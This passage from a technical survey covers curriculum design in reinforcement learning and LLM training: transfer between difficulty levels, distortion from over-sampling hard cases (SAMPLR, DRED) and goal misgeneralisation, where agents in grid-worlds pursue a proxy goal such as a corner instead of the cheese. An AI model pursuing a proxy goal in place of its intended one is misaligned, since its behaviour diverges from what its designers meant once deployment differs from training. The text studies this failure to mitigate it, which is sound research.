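A model with ability 1 would get 73 per cent of questions of difficulty 0 right and 12 per cent of questions of difficulty 3. The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded answers at once. Kordi and colleagues applied it to six benchmarks covering maths, science, general knowledge and reasoning, with results from at least 4,354 models on each.

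The resulting difficulties matched human ones poorly. On GSM8K, questions with more reasoning steps tended to be harder for models (a rank correlation of 0.49), but on MATH the correlation was −0.08.

They sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest, then trained a model on one bin and tested it on the other nine. They did this for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All the training was supervised, so the experiments did not directly test the effect of rare rewards.

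Transfer was strongest between neighbouring difficulty bins and weakened as the gap grew, both from easy to hard and from hard to easy. At larger gaps, the model sometimes did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test, a model trained on the easiest bin improved on nearby bins but did badly from about the middle of the scale upwards. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest questions made the model worse at easy ones. On ARC, a set of school science questions, there was almost no gain in any bin. On GSM8K, the Qwen models transferred moderately well, while the Llama models mostly did not.

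Some bins were very small. The smallest benchmark, MuSR, has 756 questions, so a model trained on about 76 of them for fewer than 50 updates. Too little training may explain part of the weak transfer there. The hardest bins may also contain questions with wrong answer keys, since thousands of models would be marked wrong on those questions. Training on them would harm a model for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

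A more important limit on what the bins can show is that hard and easy questions don't always need the same knowledge or skill. In a general-knowledge test, a hard question usually needs a different fact from an easy one, so learning the easy fact doesn't help, whereas a longer sum needs the same addition more times.

### Easier versions of the same task

Skill seems to transfer much better when the hard tasks are larger versions of the easy ones. For example, Mordig and colleagues found that models trained on arithmetic chains of up to five steps got much better at chains of eleven or more.

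Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, found that training on simpler planning problems improved accuracy on more complex ones. Each problem lists the steps of a task, such as mowing a lawn, with the time each takes and which must come before which. The model must give the shortest time in which someone could finish, doing steps in parallel where possible. This is the total time of the longest chain of dependent steps. Lin and colleagues measured complexity by the number of steps and dependencies, and trained Qwen models on 802 of the simpler problems. Accuracy on the more complex problems rose most with GRPO, and only plain supervised training on answers without reasoning failed to raise it. The trained models were still less accurate on more complex problems.

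In the main experiments of the same study, Lin and colleagues wrote the planning problems in three forms (ordinary English, a graph and computer code) that need the same calculation. Training on graphs or code did not reliably help with the English version. After graph training, for example, a model added up all the times in an English problem, even though some steps could be done in parallel.

Training on graph problems first helped a small model solve problems in English. After 40 steps on graphs and then 40 on English, it solved 78.2 per cent of English problems, compared with 69.8 per cent after 80 steps on English alone. The reverse order gave 43.1 per cent. Mixing the two forms gave only 38.2 per cent, which looks like interference, although this comparison is about wording and not difficulty.

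Games give similar results. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a Rubik's Cube scrambled with three turns could also solve cubes scrambled with four or five. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on Sokoban and MineSweeper, then made the games harder by adding boxes and mines. Success fell as the boards got harder. At every level, agents that had trained over several linked attempts at each board, writing notes on what went wrong, did better than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The gap at the hardest level was 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper. How well a skill carries over therefore depends partly on what the agent learned in training, such as how to explore an unfamiliar board.

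### From hard tasks to easier ones

The evidence that training on hard tasks improves performance on other tasks comes mostly from cases where the learner can already solve some of the hard ones. In *Chart-RL* (2026), a model learned to answer questions about charts. When trained on easy tasks, it soon reached about 90 per cent accuracy on them, learned little more, and ended about 1 per cent worse on two benchmarks. When trained on hard tasks, it started at about 20 per cent accuracy and kept improving. Its benchmark scores rose from about 35 and 36 points to 41.1 and 40.6, relative gains of 16.8 and 11.5 per cent.

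A hard task with a 20 per cent success rate is very different from the ones in POPE. Eight attempts at it produce a mix of right and wrong answers 83 per cent of the time, so by the standard of the previous sections it is close to intermediate difficulty.

Skill learned on hard tasks also carries over unevenly to easier ones. Ding and Ye found strong carry-over for Sudoku but weaker carry-over for the other tasks they tested, and the Blocksworld model trained only on long problems solved just half of the shortest ones.

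The choice between easy and hard problems matters less when the learner doesn't need to solve a problem to learn from it. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) used on-policy distillation, where a stronger teacher model gives feedback on the learner's own answers. Training on primary-school maths and training on extremely hard competition maths both produced large improvements, with final averages less than two points apart. Models trained on a more varied mixture generally did better than models trained on either set alone.

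### Sorting problems by 256 attempts

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a curriculum around what the current model can just about reach. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each problem, and the researchers record which attempt is the first to succeed, averaged over three rounds of sampling. This gives five groups:

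- *Easy*: the first attempt succeeds.
- *Medium*: 2 to 8 attempts.
- *Hard*: more than 8 and up to 32.
- *Frontier*: more than 32 and up to 256.
- *Beyond*: no success in 256 attempts.

A problem in the last group almost certainly has a success rate below 1.2 per cent, so eight GRPO attempts at it would include a success less than a tenth of the time. Cai and colleagues therefore take 20 to 43 problems from the last two groups and have a teacher model write solutions. The learner trains briefly on these solutions, then practises with GRPO on problems from a range of groups. The whole cycle runs three times.

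Across five models, pass@256 on three maths tests rose by an average of 9.8 points after training, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models never solved, but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

This is good evidence that training can help a model solve problems it couldn't solve before, but weak evidence for easy-to-hard transfer. The teacher's solutions bring in new information, and no run used the solutions or the curriculum alone. The ranges also don't always move from easy to hard. One model started with only the *Beyond* problems and finished with all five groups. Another, Qwen3-8B, used the same range in every cycle and did slightly better with ordinary GRPO on two of the three tests.

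### Why the results differ

Most of the positive results involve small steps in difficulty, such as from three turns of a cube to four or five. Kordi and colleagues measured this directly and found that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. In POPE, the easy problems had a success rate of about 30 per cent and the hard ones less than 1 per cent, with no problems in between. Huang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning stalls at gaps like this even when all the tasks use the same skill.

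Longer chains, larger plans and cubes with more turns reuse skills the learner practised on smaller ones, but competition problems of different difficulty may share very few skills. The two-problem experiment in POPE held the easy problem's difficulty constant and varied just its similarity to the hard one, and only the unrelated problem did clear harm.

**A starting success rate above zero** may be part of the explanation. In *Chart-RL*, the model already solved a fifth of the hard tasks, so updates from those tasks could compete with updates from easy ones. In the ray interference example, the hard task got worse because its updates were too small. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised models of Kordi and colleagues always had the right answers and transfer was still narrow.

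These explanations are hard to separate in the existing data because problems far apart in difficulty usually also differ in content and starting success rate. An experiment using program-generated tasks could separate them. It would combine hard tasks at each of several starting success rates, say 0, 1 and 10 per cent, with either shorter versions of the same procedure or unrelated problems that are equally easy for the model. Only some mixtures would include intermediate lengths. Every run would make the same number of attempts at the hard tasks, with the easy ones as extra, and tests would use new problems at every level.

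If an unrelated easy task still slowed the hard one under these conditions, dilution couldn't be the reason. A further run could drop the easy tasks once the model had mastered them. Ray interference predicts that the hard tasks would then recover slowly, at about the same rate as if the easy tasks had stayed, because a mastered task hardly changes the weights. If the hard tasks never recovered, the easy training must have done some other damage, such as making the model's attempts too alike to find a new solution.

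## Whether a focus on hard tasks distorts what is learned

If hard cases are much more common in training than in use, a learner can make poor decisions even without losing any skills. Choosing or generating levels can also pull training so far from the intended tasks that the learner gets good at other tasks instead.

### Ice that the driver can't see

Suppose 5 per cent of roads have ice that the driver can't detect. Driving fast earns 1 on a dry road and −5 on an icy one, and driving slowly always earns 0.5. On the true mix of roads, driving fast earns 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−5) = 0.70 on average, so it is better. Now suppose a curriculum makes half the training roads icy, because the learner does worst there. Driving fast then earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2 on average, and the learner comes to drive slowly everywhere. On the true mix of roads, it therefore earns 0.20 less per road than it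 would by driving fast.

Driving slowly is the best policy for the training mix, so more training on that mix won't correct it. This can happen even when far fewer than 50 per cent of the training roads are icy. If a share q of the roads is icy, driving fast earns 1 − 6q on average, which is less than the 0.5 earned by driving slowly once q exceeds one in twelve, or about 8.3 per cent.

A teacher that maximises regret would settle at that point. Driving slowly on a dry road has a regret of 0.5, and driving fast on an icy one has a regret of 5.5. When the teacher and learner reach equilibrium, one road in twelve is icy and the learner drives fast one time in twelve. The learner's regret is then about 0.46 on both kinds of road, the lowest possible worst-case regret, but its average reward on the true mix of roads is only 0.52 per road.

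This assumes that the true rate is 5 per cent and will stay there. For someone who thinks the rate could rise above 8.3 per cent, driving slowly is a sensible precaution.

### When the shift does harm

The icy road comes from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, who call the problem *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. They write the value of a policy π, after the learner has observed a history τ, as

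V(π | τ) ∝ Σ_θ P(θ) P(τ | θ) V(π | τ, θ)

Here θ is a feature of the task, such as whether the road is icy. P(θ) is how often the feature takes that value, P(τ | θ) is the chance of observing τ if it does, and V(π | τ, θ) is the return the policy would then get. A curriculum changes only P(θ). If only one value of θ is consistent with τ, the sum has one term, and changing P(θ) can't change which policy is best. So the shift can do harm only when the learner can't infer the feature from what it has observed.

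If the learner can see the ice, for example, the best policy is to drive slowly on ice and fast elsewhere, whether 5 or 50 per cent of the roads are icy. But the training mix must contain every situation that occurs in use. If a filter drops dry roads altogether, the learner may do badly on them even though it can see that they are dry.

An imperfect clue to whether a task is hard only partly protects the learner from this distortion. Suppose frost appears on the verge of 80 per cent of icy roads and 10 per cent of dry ones. At the true rate of ice, a frosty road has a 30 per cent chance of being icy and a frost-free one about 1 per cent, so the best policy is to slow down only for frost. If half the training roads are icy, a frost-free road has an 18 per cent chance of ice, and the learner slows down there too.

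For most maths problems, training more often on the hard ones doesn't change which answer is right, because the text contains everything that determines the answer. It could distort what a model learns when the text leaves something out. For example, some people read the date 04/05 as 4 May and others as 5 April. If most users put the day first, a language model should answer on that basis. It will then get every month-first question wrong, and a rule that favours frequent failures will pick those questions until the model changes its default.

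The condition describes the best possible policy, which a real network may never reach. Interference between tasks, described in the previous section, can harm learning even when everything is visible.

Heavy penalties early in training can also make an agent over-cautious. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) describes agents that stopped exploring after such penalties. With one algorithm, which keeps penalties below a set limit, a stricter limit made the agent more conservative, and under the strictest it learned not to move. So if a driver is slow everywhere, the training mix did not necessarily have too much ice.

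### Practising on ice at the true odds

The simplest remedy is to stop the curriculum from controlling the hidden feature. The curriculum still picks the length and shape of the road, but ice appears at random, at its true rate. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. Its drawback is that the learner rarely practises on ice, so it may never learn to recover from a skid.

Their own method, SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), adds a correction to the robust version of prioritised level replay. In their car-racing test, it works like this:

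1. Replay picks a track with a high estimated regret, which may have far more ice than usual.
2. At each step, a second simulator copies the exact physical state of the car.
3. The second simulator redraws the ice on every tile the car hasn't reached yet. The rate depends on how common ice really is and how much of it the car has met so far.
4. The car acts in the second simulator, and the learner trains on the reward and next state from there.

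The learner gets into situations that are rare on ordinary tracks, such as sliding towards a bend, but the outcomes it trains on occur as often as they would in reality. In the one-decision road example, SAMPLR would do no more than naive grounding, because nothing happens before the learner chooses a speed.

Jiang and colleagues prove that if the method trains a policy to within ε of the best on the levels where its regret is largest, the policy is within ε of the best on every level that can occur, including rare ones. Ordinary training on the true mix gives a weaker guarantee, because a policy within ε of the best on average could still fall up to 100ε short on a type of level that makes up 1 per cent of the mix. Like the other guarantees for regret-based training, this one assumes that the teacher finds the levels with the largest regret.

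In the first of two experiments, the fruit game, an agent had to get through up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, and then eat either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct on 70 per cent of levels and earned a reward of 3, while the banana was correct on the rest and earned 10. The agent couldn't tell which kind of level it was on, so the best policy was to always eat the banana, which earned an average of 3.0, compared with 2.1 for always eating the apple.

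The apple becomes the better choice when it is the correct fruit on more than 77 per cent of levels, so a small shift in the mix of levels is enough to change which fruit the agent should choose. Under prioritised level replay, the share of apple levels swung back and forth during training, and the agent did worse than under any other method. With uniform sampling, the agent's average return levelled off at about 1.0 because it seldom got through the rooms. When replay drew the correct fruit at its true rate, the agent learned to choose the banana and solved levels with more rooms.

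The swings in the fruit game also harmed learning, because the agent had no stable mix of tasks to learn from. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) treats this as a general problem. Any reinforcement learner's data change as its policy changes, and an adaptive curriculum adds a second source of change.

In the other experiment, each tile of a racing track could have invisible black ice, on which the car could neither brake nor accelerate. The ice rate varied from track to track and averaged about 6 per cent. The agents trained on random tracks and were tested on longer, harder tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits. The table shows average returns over ten runs.

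| Ice on the test tracks | Uniform sampling | Level replay | Replay with ice at the true rate | SAMPLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True mix (about 6 per cent) | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20 per cent | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40 per cent | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60 per cent | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80 per cent | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR lost no performance on the true mix and did clearly better at 40 per cent ice and above. Ordinary replay was the worst method in every row, and it exposed the agent to less ice than uniform sampling did. Jiang and colleagues think this happened because regret grows with the available return, and ice-free tracks offer higher returns. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a distorted mix does harm, but it doesn't show the over-cautious driving that the theory predicts. It also shows that a method meant to find hard cases can sample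 them less often than uniform sampling does.

SAMPLR had ideal conditions in this 2022 test. The second simulator was a perfect copy of the first, and the method used the exact distribution of ice rates across tracks. In practice, people often know least about the frequency of the rare disasters they most want to train for.

### Memorised levels and the wrong levels

Training on a limited set of levels can also distort learning, because the learner can recognise each level and remember what to do there, which doesn't help on new levels. Choosing levels well reduces this memorising, and so does generating new ones, but the generated levels may not resemble the tasks that matter. Garcin, Guo and colleagues studied both effects in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and Garcin, Doran and colleagues extended the work in *DRED*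 (2024).

Suppose green tiles mark the way to the exit in every maze, but one training maze also has a shortcut. An agent that recognises this maze from its first view can take the shortcut and ignore the tiles. If a new maze looks the same at the start, the agent will head for a shortcut that isn't there.

Garcin and colleagues measure memorising by the *mutual information* between the network's internal activations, b, and the identity of the level, i:

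I = H(i) + average of log p(i | b)

H(i) is the uncertainty, before reading the activations, about which level they come from, and p(i | b) is the probability that a simple classifier assigns to the correct level after reading them. With 200 equally likely levels, H(i) is log 200, or about 5.3. If the classifier always identifies the level with certainty, p is 1, log p is 0, and I is 5.3. If the activations carry no information about the level, p is 1/200 and I is 0.

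This quantity limits how far an agent's average return on new levels can fall below its average return on the training levels:

gap ≤ √(2D² I / N)

N is the number of training levels, and every return lies between −D/2 and D/2. Quadrupling N while keeping I fixed would halve the limit.

Garcin and colleagues explain why the original version of prioritised level replay, which favours levels with large critic errors, reduces memorising. Two levels can look the same at some point but lead to different returns, and the critic can predict both returns correctly only if the network has identified the level. Very small errors on a level therefore suggest that the network has memorised it, and replay picks that level less often.

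The experiments used the 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels per game. The table shows scores averaged over the games and scaled so that uniform sampling gets 100 on new levels.

| Levels favoured | Classifier names the right level (per cent) | Mutual information | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (uniform sampling) | 49 | 3.31 | 153 | 100 |
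| Large critic errors | 35 | 2.61 | 170 | 130 |
| Low mutual information | 19 | 2.00 | 113 | 97 |

Favouring levels with large critic errors narrowed the score gap between training and new levels from 53 points to 40 and raised both scores. Favouring levels with low mutual information narrowed the gap to 16, but mostly by making the agent worse on its training levels, so reducing memorisation is not enough by itself. Across games and rules, the correlation between mutual information and the size of the gap was 0.6.

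In Miner, one of the games where replay didn't help, the problem was the mix of levels replay chose. Agents trained with replay scored about as well on those levels as agents trained with uniform sampling did on the full set, but they scored worse on the full set, and adding training levels didn't raise their scores on new ones. Garcin and colleagues call the drop from the chosen levels to the full set the *shift gap*, the average return on the training mix minus the average return on levels drawn uniformly from the original set.

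To keep new levels within the rules of the task, DRED (data-regularised environment design) generates levels that resemble a set of examples. It trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each example into a short code and rebuilds the level from it. DRED then blends the codes of two examples and decodes the result into a new level. It keeps a generated level only if the agent has solved it at least once, which excludes impossible levels. Training starts with only the examples, and the share of picks for which generated levels are eligible rises steadily until training ends.

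They tested it on mazes where green moss tiles were more common near the exit and lava tiles more common far from it. The agent saw only nearby squares, so the best policy was to head for moss and avoid lava. Every method trained for 27,000 updates, and the first three in the table started from 512 example mazes. The last column shows results on mazes with nine times the area of the training mazes.

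| Method | New mazes solved (per cent) | Unusual mazes solved (per cent) | Large mazes solved (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform sampling of the examples | 77 | 40 | 13 |
| Level replay on the examples | 79 | 45 | 10 |
| DRED | 95 | 87 | 46 |
| Uniform sampling of random mazes | 49 | 46 | 16 |
| ACCEL (edited random mazes) | 36 | 31 | 6 |

ACCEL agents did well on the mazes ACCEL generated for them, where moss and lava had no reliable connection with the exit, but they did not learn to solve the target mazes, where moss and lava helped to locate it. Garcin and colleagues (2023) called this over-generalisation.

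Two variants help to show which part of DRED produced the benefit. One replaced the autoencoder with ACCEL's random edits but kept the gradual introduction of new levels, and it solved 89 per cent of the new mazes. The other used the same edits on the same examples but added generated levels without restriction from the start, and it solved 57 per cent. So most of the benefit came from staying close to the real examples early in training. The further gain from using the autoencoder, from 89 to 95 per cent, is less certain, because average returns with the autoencoder and with random edits did not differ significantly over five runs.

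The researchers built this task to expose the problem. In an ordinary maze benchmark, every solvable maze counts as a fair example, so there is no further rule for random generation to break. DRED should matter most where realistic tasks are a small and structured part of what a simulator can produce, such as real street maps among all possible street maps. It needs only a sample of real tasks, whereas SAMPLR needs to know how often each task really occurs.

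### Average against worst-case performance

The reported results only partly support the common view that average and worst-case performance trade off against each other. RoML usually did better on the worst tasks and slightly worse on average, whereas Sampling For Learnability improved worst-case scores with about the same average.

In the widest comparison, *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (October 2026), Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 methods, five times each. Eight numbers described each terrain, including its slope, stair height and gap width. The robots could not see the ground and could detect the terrain only by feel.

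For four of the five robots, the methods that did best on the worst quarter of levels were also among the best on average. On the fifth, Spot, all 14 methods had average success rates between 14 and 18 per cent. The researchers scored the worst levels on fresh episodes, as Rutherford and colleagues did.

The table gives success rates in per cent for two of the robots. The random levels had a quarter of the full difficulty, and the unfamiliar terrain included only types that no method used in training, such as regular staircases and trenches.

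| Training levels | Go1, random levels | Go1, unfamiliar terrain | Barkour, random levels | Barkour, unfamiliar terrain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, full difficulty | 35 | 30 | 21 | 22 |
| Easy only | 62 | 39 | 60 | 28 |
| Mixed difficulty | 61 | 43 | 36 | 34 |
| Harder after success, easier after failure | 62 | 46 | 60 | 43 |
| Replay of levels with high learnability | 45 | 41 | 31 | 45 |

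Training on uniform, full-difficulty levels was never among the best methods, even when the test used the same levels. Matching the training mix to the test therefore does not guarantee the best result when the tasks are too hard to learn from directly. But the methods that did well on random levels did not always do well elsewhere. On Go1, training on easy levels alone matched the success-driven curriculum on random levels but fell 7 points behind it on unfamiliar terrain. On Barkour the difference was about 14 points. Testing only on random levels would have hidden these gaps. Both robots were still improving when training ended, so a longer run might change the ranking of the methods.

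Average and worst-case scores can rise together partly because the learner is still far from its limit, so better training improves both. They should conflict mainly when the agent must take the same action in easy and hard cases, as when it cannot see ice, or when its network has no spare capacity.

Some designers avoid the choice by keeping two policies. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) uses one policy for ordinary situations and a specialist for critical ones. To explain why, it compares two training pools that each draw 10 critical and 100 ordinary samples per batch. One pool repeats a single critical scenario and varies the ordinary ones, while the other repeats a single ordinary scenario and varies the critical ones. According to the paper, training on the first pool should give better results in ordinary situations, and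 training on the second should give better results in critical ones. This would mean that the variety of hard tasks matters as well as their share. A system with two policies still needs a signal for which one should act, and a hazard such as invisible ice doesn't provide one.

### Language models

In January 2026, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, tested a version of hard-task training at the technology company Tencent. Their method sorts problems into groups by the model's recent pass@8 and tracks the average training loss of each group. It then multiplies the GRPO scores of problems in group g by

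w(g) = exp(η × S(g))

where S(g) is the group's smoothed average loss and η sets how strongly the method favours high-loss groups. The model still makes the same number of attempts, but attempts at problems in high-loss groups change it more.

In a small study on MATH, accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9 per cent with ordinary GRPO to 39.6 per cent. In the main experiments, average accuracy also rose for all three models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on all six tests, though in one case by only 0.05 points. For the largest model, it rose from 73.5 to 76.2 per cent on 500 MATH problems and from 14.4 to 16.0 per cent on AIME.

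This is evidence against a trade-off, with some reservations. The worst-group and average results come from separate experiments, and the main results use each run's best checkpoint. The weights also don't have to average 1, so the method may have trained with larger steps than the baseline, which could explain some of the gain. Finally, the weight went mostly to groups with a pass@8 between 0.6 and 0.9, or a success rate of about 11 to 25 per cent per attempt, so these were hard problems that the model could already solve sometimes.

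On problems beyond the model's reach, a trade-off does appear between the range of problems solved and reliability. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) varied the number of attempts per problem under a fixed computing budget. On problems that the starting model had failed all 128 times, more attempts per problem raised pass@k, the share solved at least once in k tries, but lowered the share solved in all k tries and the average reward.

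*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), however, argues on theoretical grounds that hard questions should get more attempts than easy ones, citing a result that models generalise better when their loss is more even across training examples.

Results can also be uneven without a curriculum. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on whether its programs were correct sometimes got worse at some difficulty levels during training. So if a model gets worse at easy problems after training on hard ones, a comparison run without a curriculum is needed to tell whether the curriculum was the cause.

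Another option is to let users choose how much weight bad cases get when they use the model. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a model to raise its average reward on the worst α per cent of outcomes, with α fixed during training. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single model that takes α as an input. This model scored slightly below models trained separately for each value of α.

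### What would settle the question

The decisive experiment would use tasks with a feature, like the ice, whose true frequency the researchers set. The learner would see the feature in some runs, get a partial clue in others, and get no clue in the rest. The researchers would train each version in three ways: on the true mix, on a mix with too many hard cases, and on that same distorted mix with SAMPLR's correction. After both short and long training, they would report average return on the true mix, worst-case return on fresh episodes, and average return at several other frequencies of the feature.

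If the distorted task mix causes the harm, the harm should appear only when the learner can't observe the feature, and it should disappear after the correction. Harm that appears even when the learner can observe the feature would suggest interference or too small a network. Over-caution that remains after the correction would suggest heavy penalties early in training.

A similar test for language models could use ambiguous dates instead of ice. Researchers could assume that 90 per cent of the dates the model will face in use are day-first, over-sample month-first dates in training, and check whether the model's default reading changes. Adding a sentence that gives the user's country would show which format is meant, and the over-sampling should then do no harm.

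## Which goal the learner adopts

The choice of training tasks can also leave a learner with all the skills it needs but the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse in a simulated maze gets a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, and in nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top left-hand corner. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese and one that has learned to go to the corner will earn almost the same reward. If the cheese is somewhere else in deployment, the second mouse will still find its way round the walls, but it will go to the corner instead of the cheese.

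Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first empirical demonstrations of it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and distinguished it from the more familiar failure in which a learner does nothing sensible in a new situation. The unintended goal, here "go to the corner", is the *proxy goal*.

### Levels that separate the two goals

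*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how the choice of training levels affects which goal the learner adopts. It defines a level as *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy goal there can reduce the learner's true return. Formally, a level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is perfect for the proxy goal gets a true return more than C below the best possible. One such policy is enough because others may reach the true goal by chance. For example, if the true goal is cheese and the proxy goal is the corner, a mouse may run into the cheese on its way to the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is perfect for the proxy goal is also perfect for the true one, so training on these levels never pushes the learner away from the proxy goal.

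Distinguishing levels have high regret for a learner with the wrong goal. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used, cheese 20 steps away is worth about 0.98. A mouse that has learned to go straight to the corner has a regret of 0 when the cheese is there, but about 0.98 when the cheese is 20 steps away somewhere else and the mouse misses it. A program that searches for high-regret levels will therefore find the distinguishing ones, even if nobody knows the proxy goal in advance.

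The mistake barely lowers the average return. If 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, the corner-seeker's average is about 0.01 below the best possible.

### The two theorems

Let α be the share of C-distinguishing levels in training and β the larger share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and V(π; Λ) is the average true return of policy π on a mix of levels Λ. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, so let ε be the distance from the optimum at which it may stop.

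The first theorem is about training for average return. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

V(π; training) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′; training) − ε
V(π; deployment) < max over π′ of V(π′; deployment) − βC

A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, which make up a share α of the training levels. Its average training loss is therefore at most α, which is within the tolerance ε for counting as near-optimal. In deployment, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.9, it is near-optimal in training but falls more than 0.81 short of optimal on average in deployment.

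The second theorem is about minimax regret. If the worst-case regret of π is within ε of the smallest achievable, then for every deployment mix

V(π; deployment) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′; deployment) − ε

Because the learner sees the whole level, a single policy could in principle be optimal on every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on any mix of levels.

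The first theorem shows only that a near-optimal policy can have the wrong goal, not that training will find one. The comparison also favours minimax regret, because getting within ε on every level is much harder than doing so on average. If training includes any distinguishing levels, a learner close enough to the best average return can't be a corner-seeker either. The practical question is which kind of training gets close enough with a realistic amount of computing.

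Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the second theorem to the case where the program that picks levels only gets within δ of the maximum regret, which weakens the guarantee from ε to ε + δ. They also prove a converse, that any policy within ε of the best on every possible mix must be within ε of the minimax-regret optimum.

The remaining extension covers learners that can't see the whole level, where the guarantee can become very weak. In the T-shaped corridors described earlier, no policy can keep its worst regret below 0.5. If the possible levels include such corridors, a mouse that goes to the corner half the time when the cheese is elsewhere still satisfies minimax regret, because its regret there is about 0.49, which is below 0.5. The refinement by Beukman and colleagues would remove this weakness by continuing to reduce regret on the other levels.

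### Three grid-worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three environments, each a 13-by-13 grid with walls on about a quarter of the squares. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that uniform sampling needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

| Environment | Ordinary training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal | Share needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
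| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left-hand corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner | 10 per cent |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish apart | Go to the dish | 1 per cent |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | Collect keys | 10 per cent |

In the Keys and Chests environment, opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key. When keys are scarce, an agent that pursues keys does nearly as well as one that pursues chests. When keys are plentiful, the key-seeking agent wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

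The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent as reference points. They compared uniform sampling with robust level replay, which trains only on stored high-regret levels, and with ACCEL, which also edits them. They ran both regret-based methods with two measures of regret. The exact measure used a program that computes the best possible return on each level. The estimate instead used the highest return the learner had achieved on the level, much as Maximum Monte Carlo does.

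In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods learned to go to the cheese when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret was the most robust, learning the intended goal in all three environments at every share above zero, even 0.001 per cent. Robust level replay with estimated regret was generally the weakest. Except in one case in Keys and Chests, the methods selected distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have.

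The researchers also checked that the agents failed because they pursued the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill. Agents that did badly on distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary ones, and in the two cheese environments they went to the corner or the dish when the cheese was elsewhere.

The regret-based methods used more computing time than uniform sampling. Every method trained for the same number of steps, but scoring levels takes extra episodes, so a run in the cheese environments took about 80 minutes instead of 40. A longer run of uniform sampling on the dish task suggests that the extra time doesn't explain the result. When 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, uniform sampling did gradually stop misgeneralising after its usual 200 million steps. At lower shares, it still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

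The thresholds of 1 and 10 per cent are specific to these set-ups. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent was enough in CoinRun, a platform game. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to make the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, all the methods, including uniform sampling, were fairly robust even when the rare levels made up a small share of training. How often rare levels must appear therefore depends partly on how conspicuous the proxy is.

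When the researchers moved the cheese to every open square of one maze in turn, some trained agents that did well overall still failed to reach it on certain squares.

Training on the levels with the lowest return failed, as it had for Dennis and colleagues. In the corner maze, for most training mixes, about 80 per cent of the levels this method stored had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18 per cent of random levels with cheese in the corner. The resulting agents did badly even on ordinary levels.

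### Why ACCEL failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than uniform sampling. The estimate relies on the learner having done well on the level at least once. Good runs are less likely to happen by chance on distinguishing levels, because those levels have only three chests to run into.

Suppose a mouse collects keys for most of the episode and opens one chest each time. Its best return so far and its current average are both about 1, so the estimated regret is 0. The best possible return is nearly 3, so the true regret is nearly 2. On a level with ten chests, the same mouse might open three on a lucky run and one or two on the others, which gives a positive estimate. The program then ranks the ordinary ten-chest level higher, and ACCEL fills its store with edited copies of it. Level replay can't make copies, which may be why the same bad estimates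 harmed it less.

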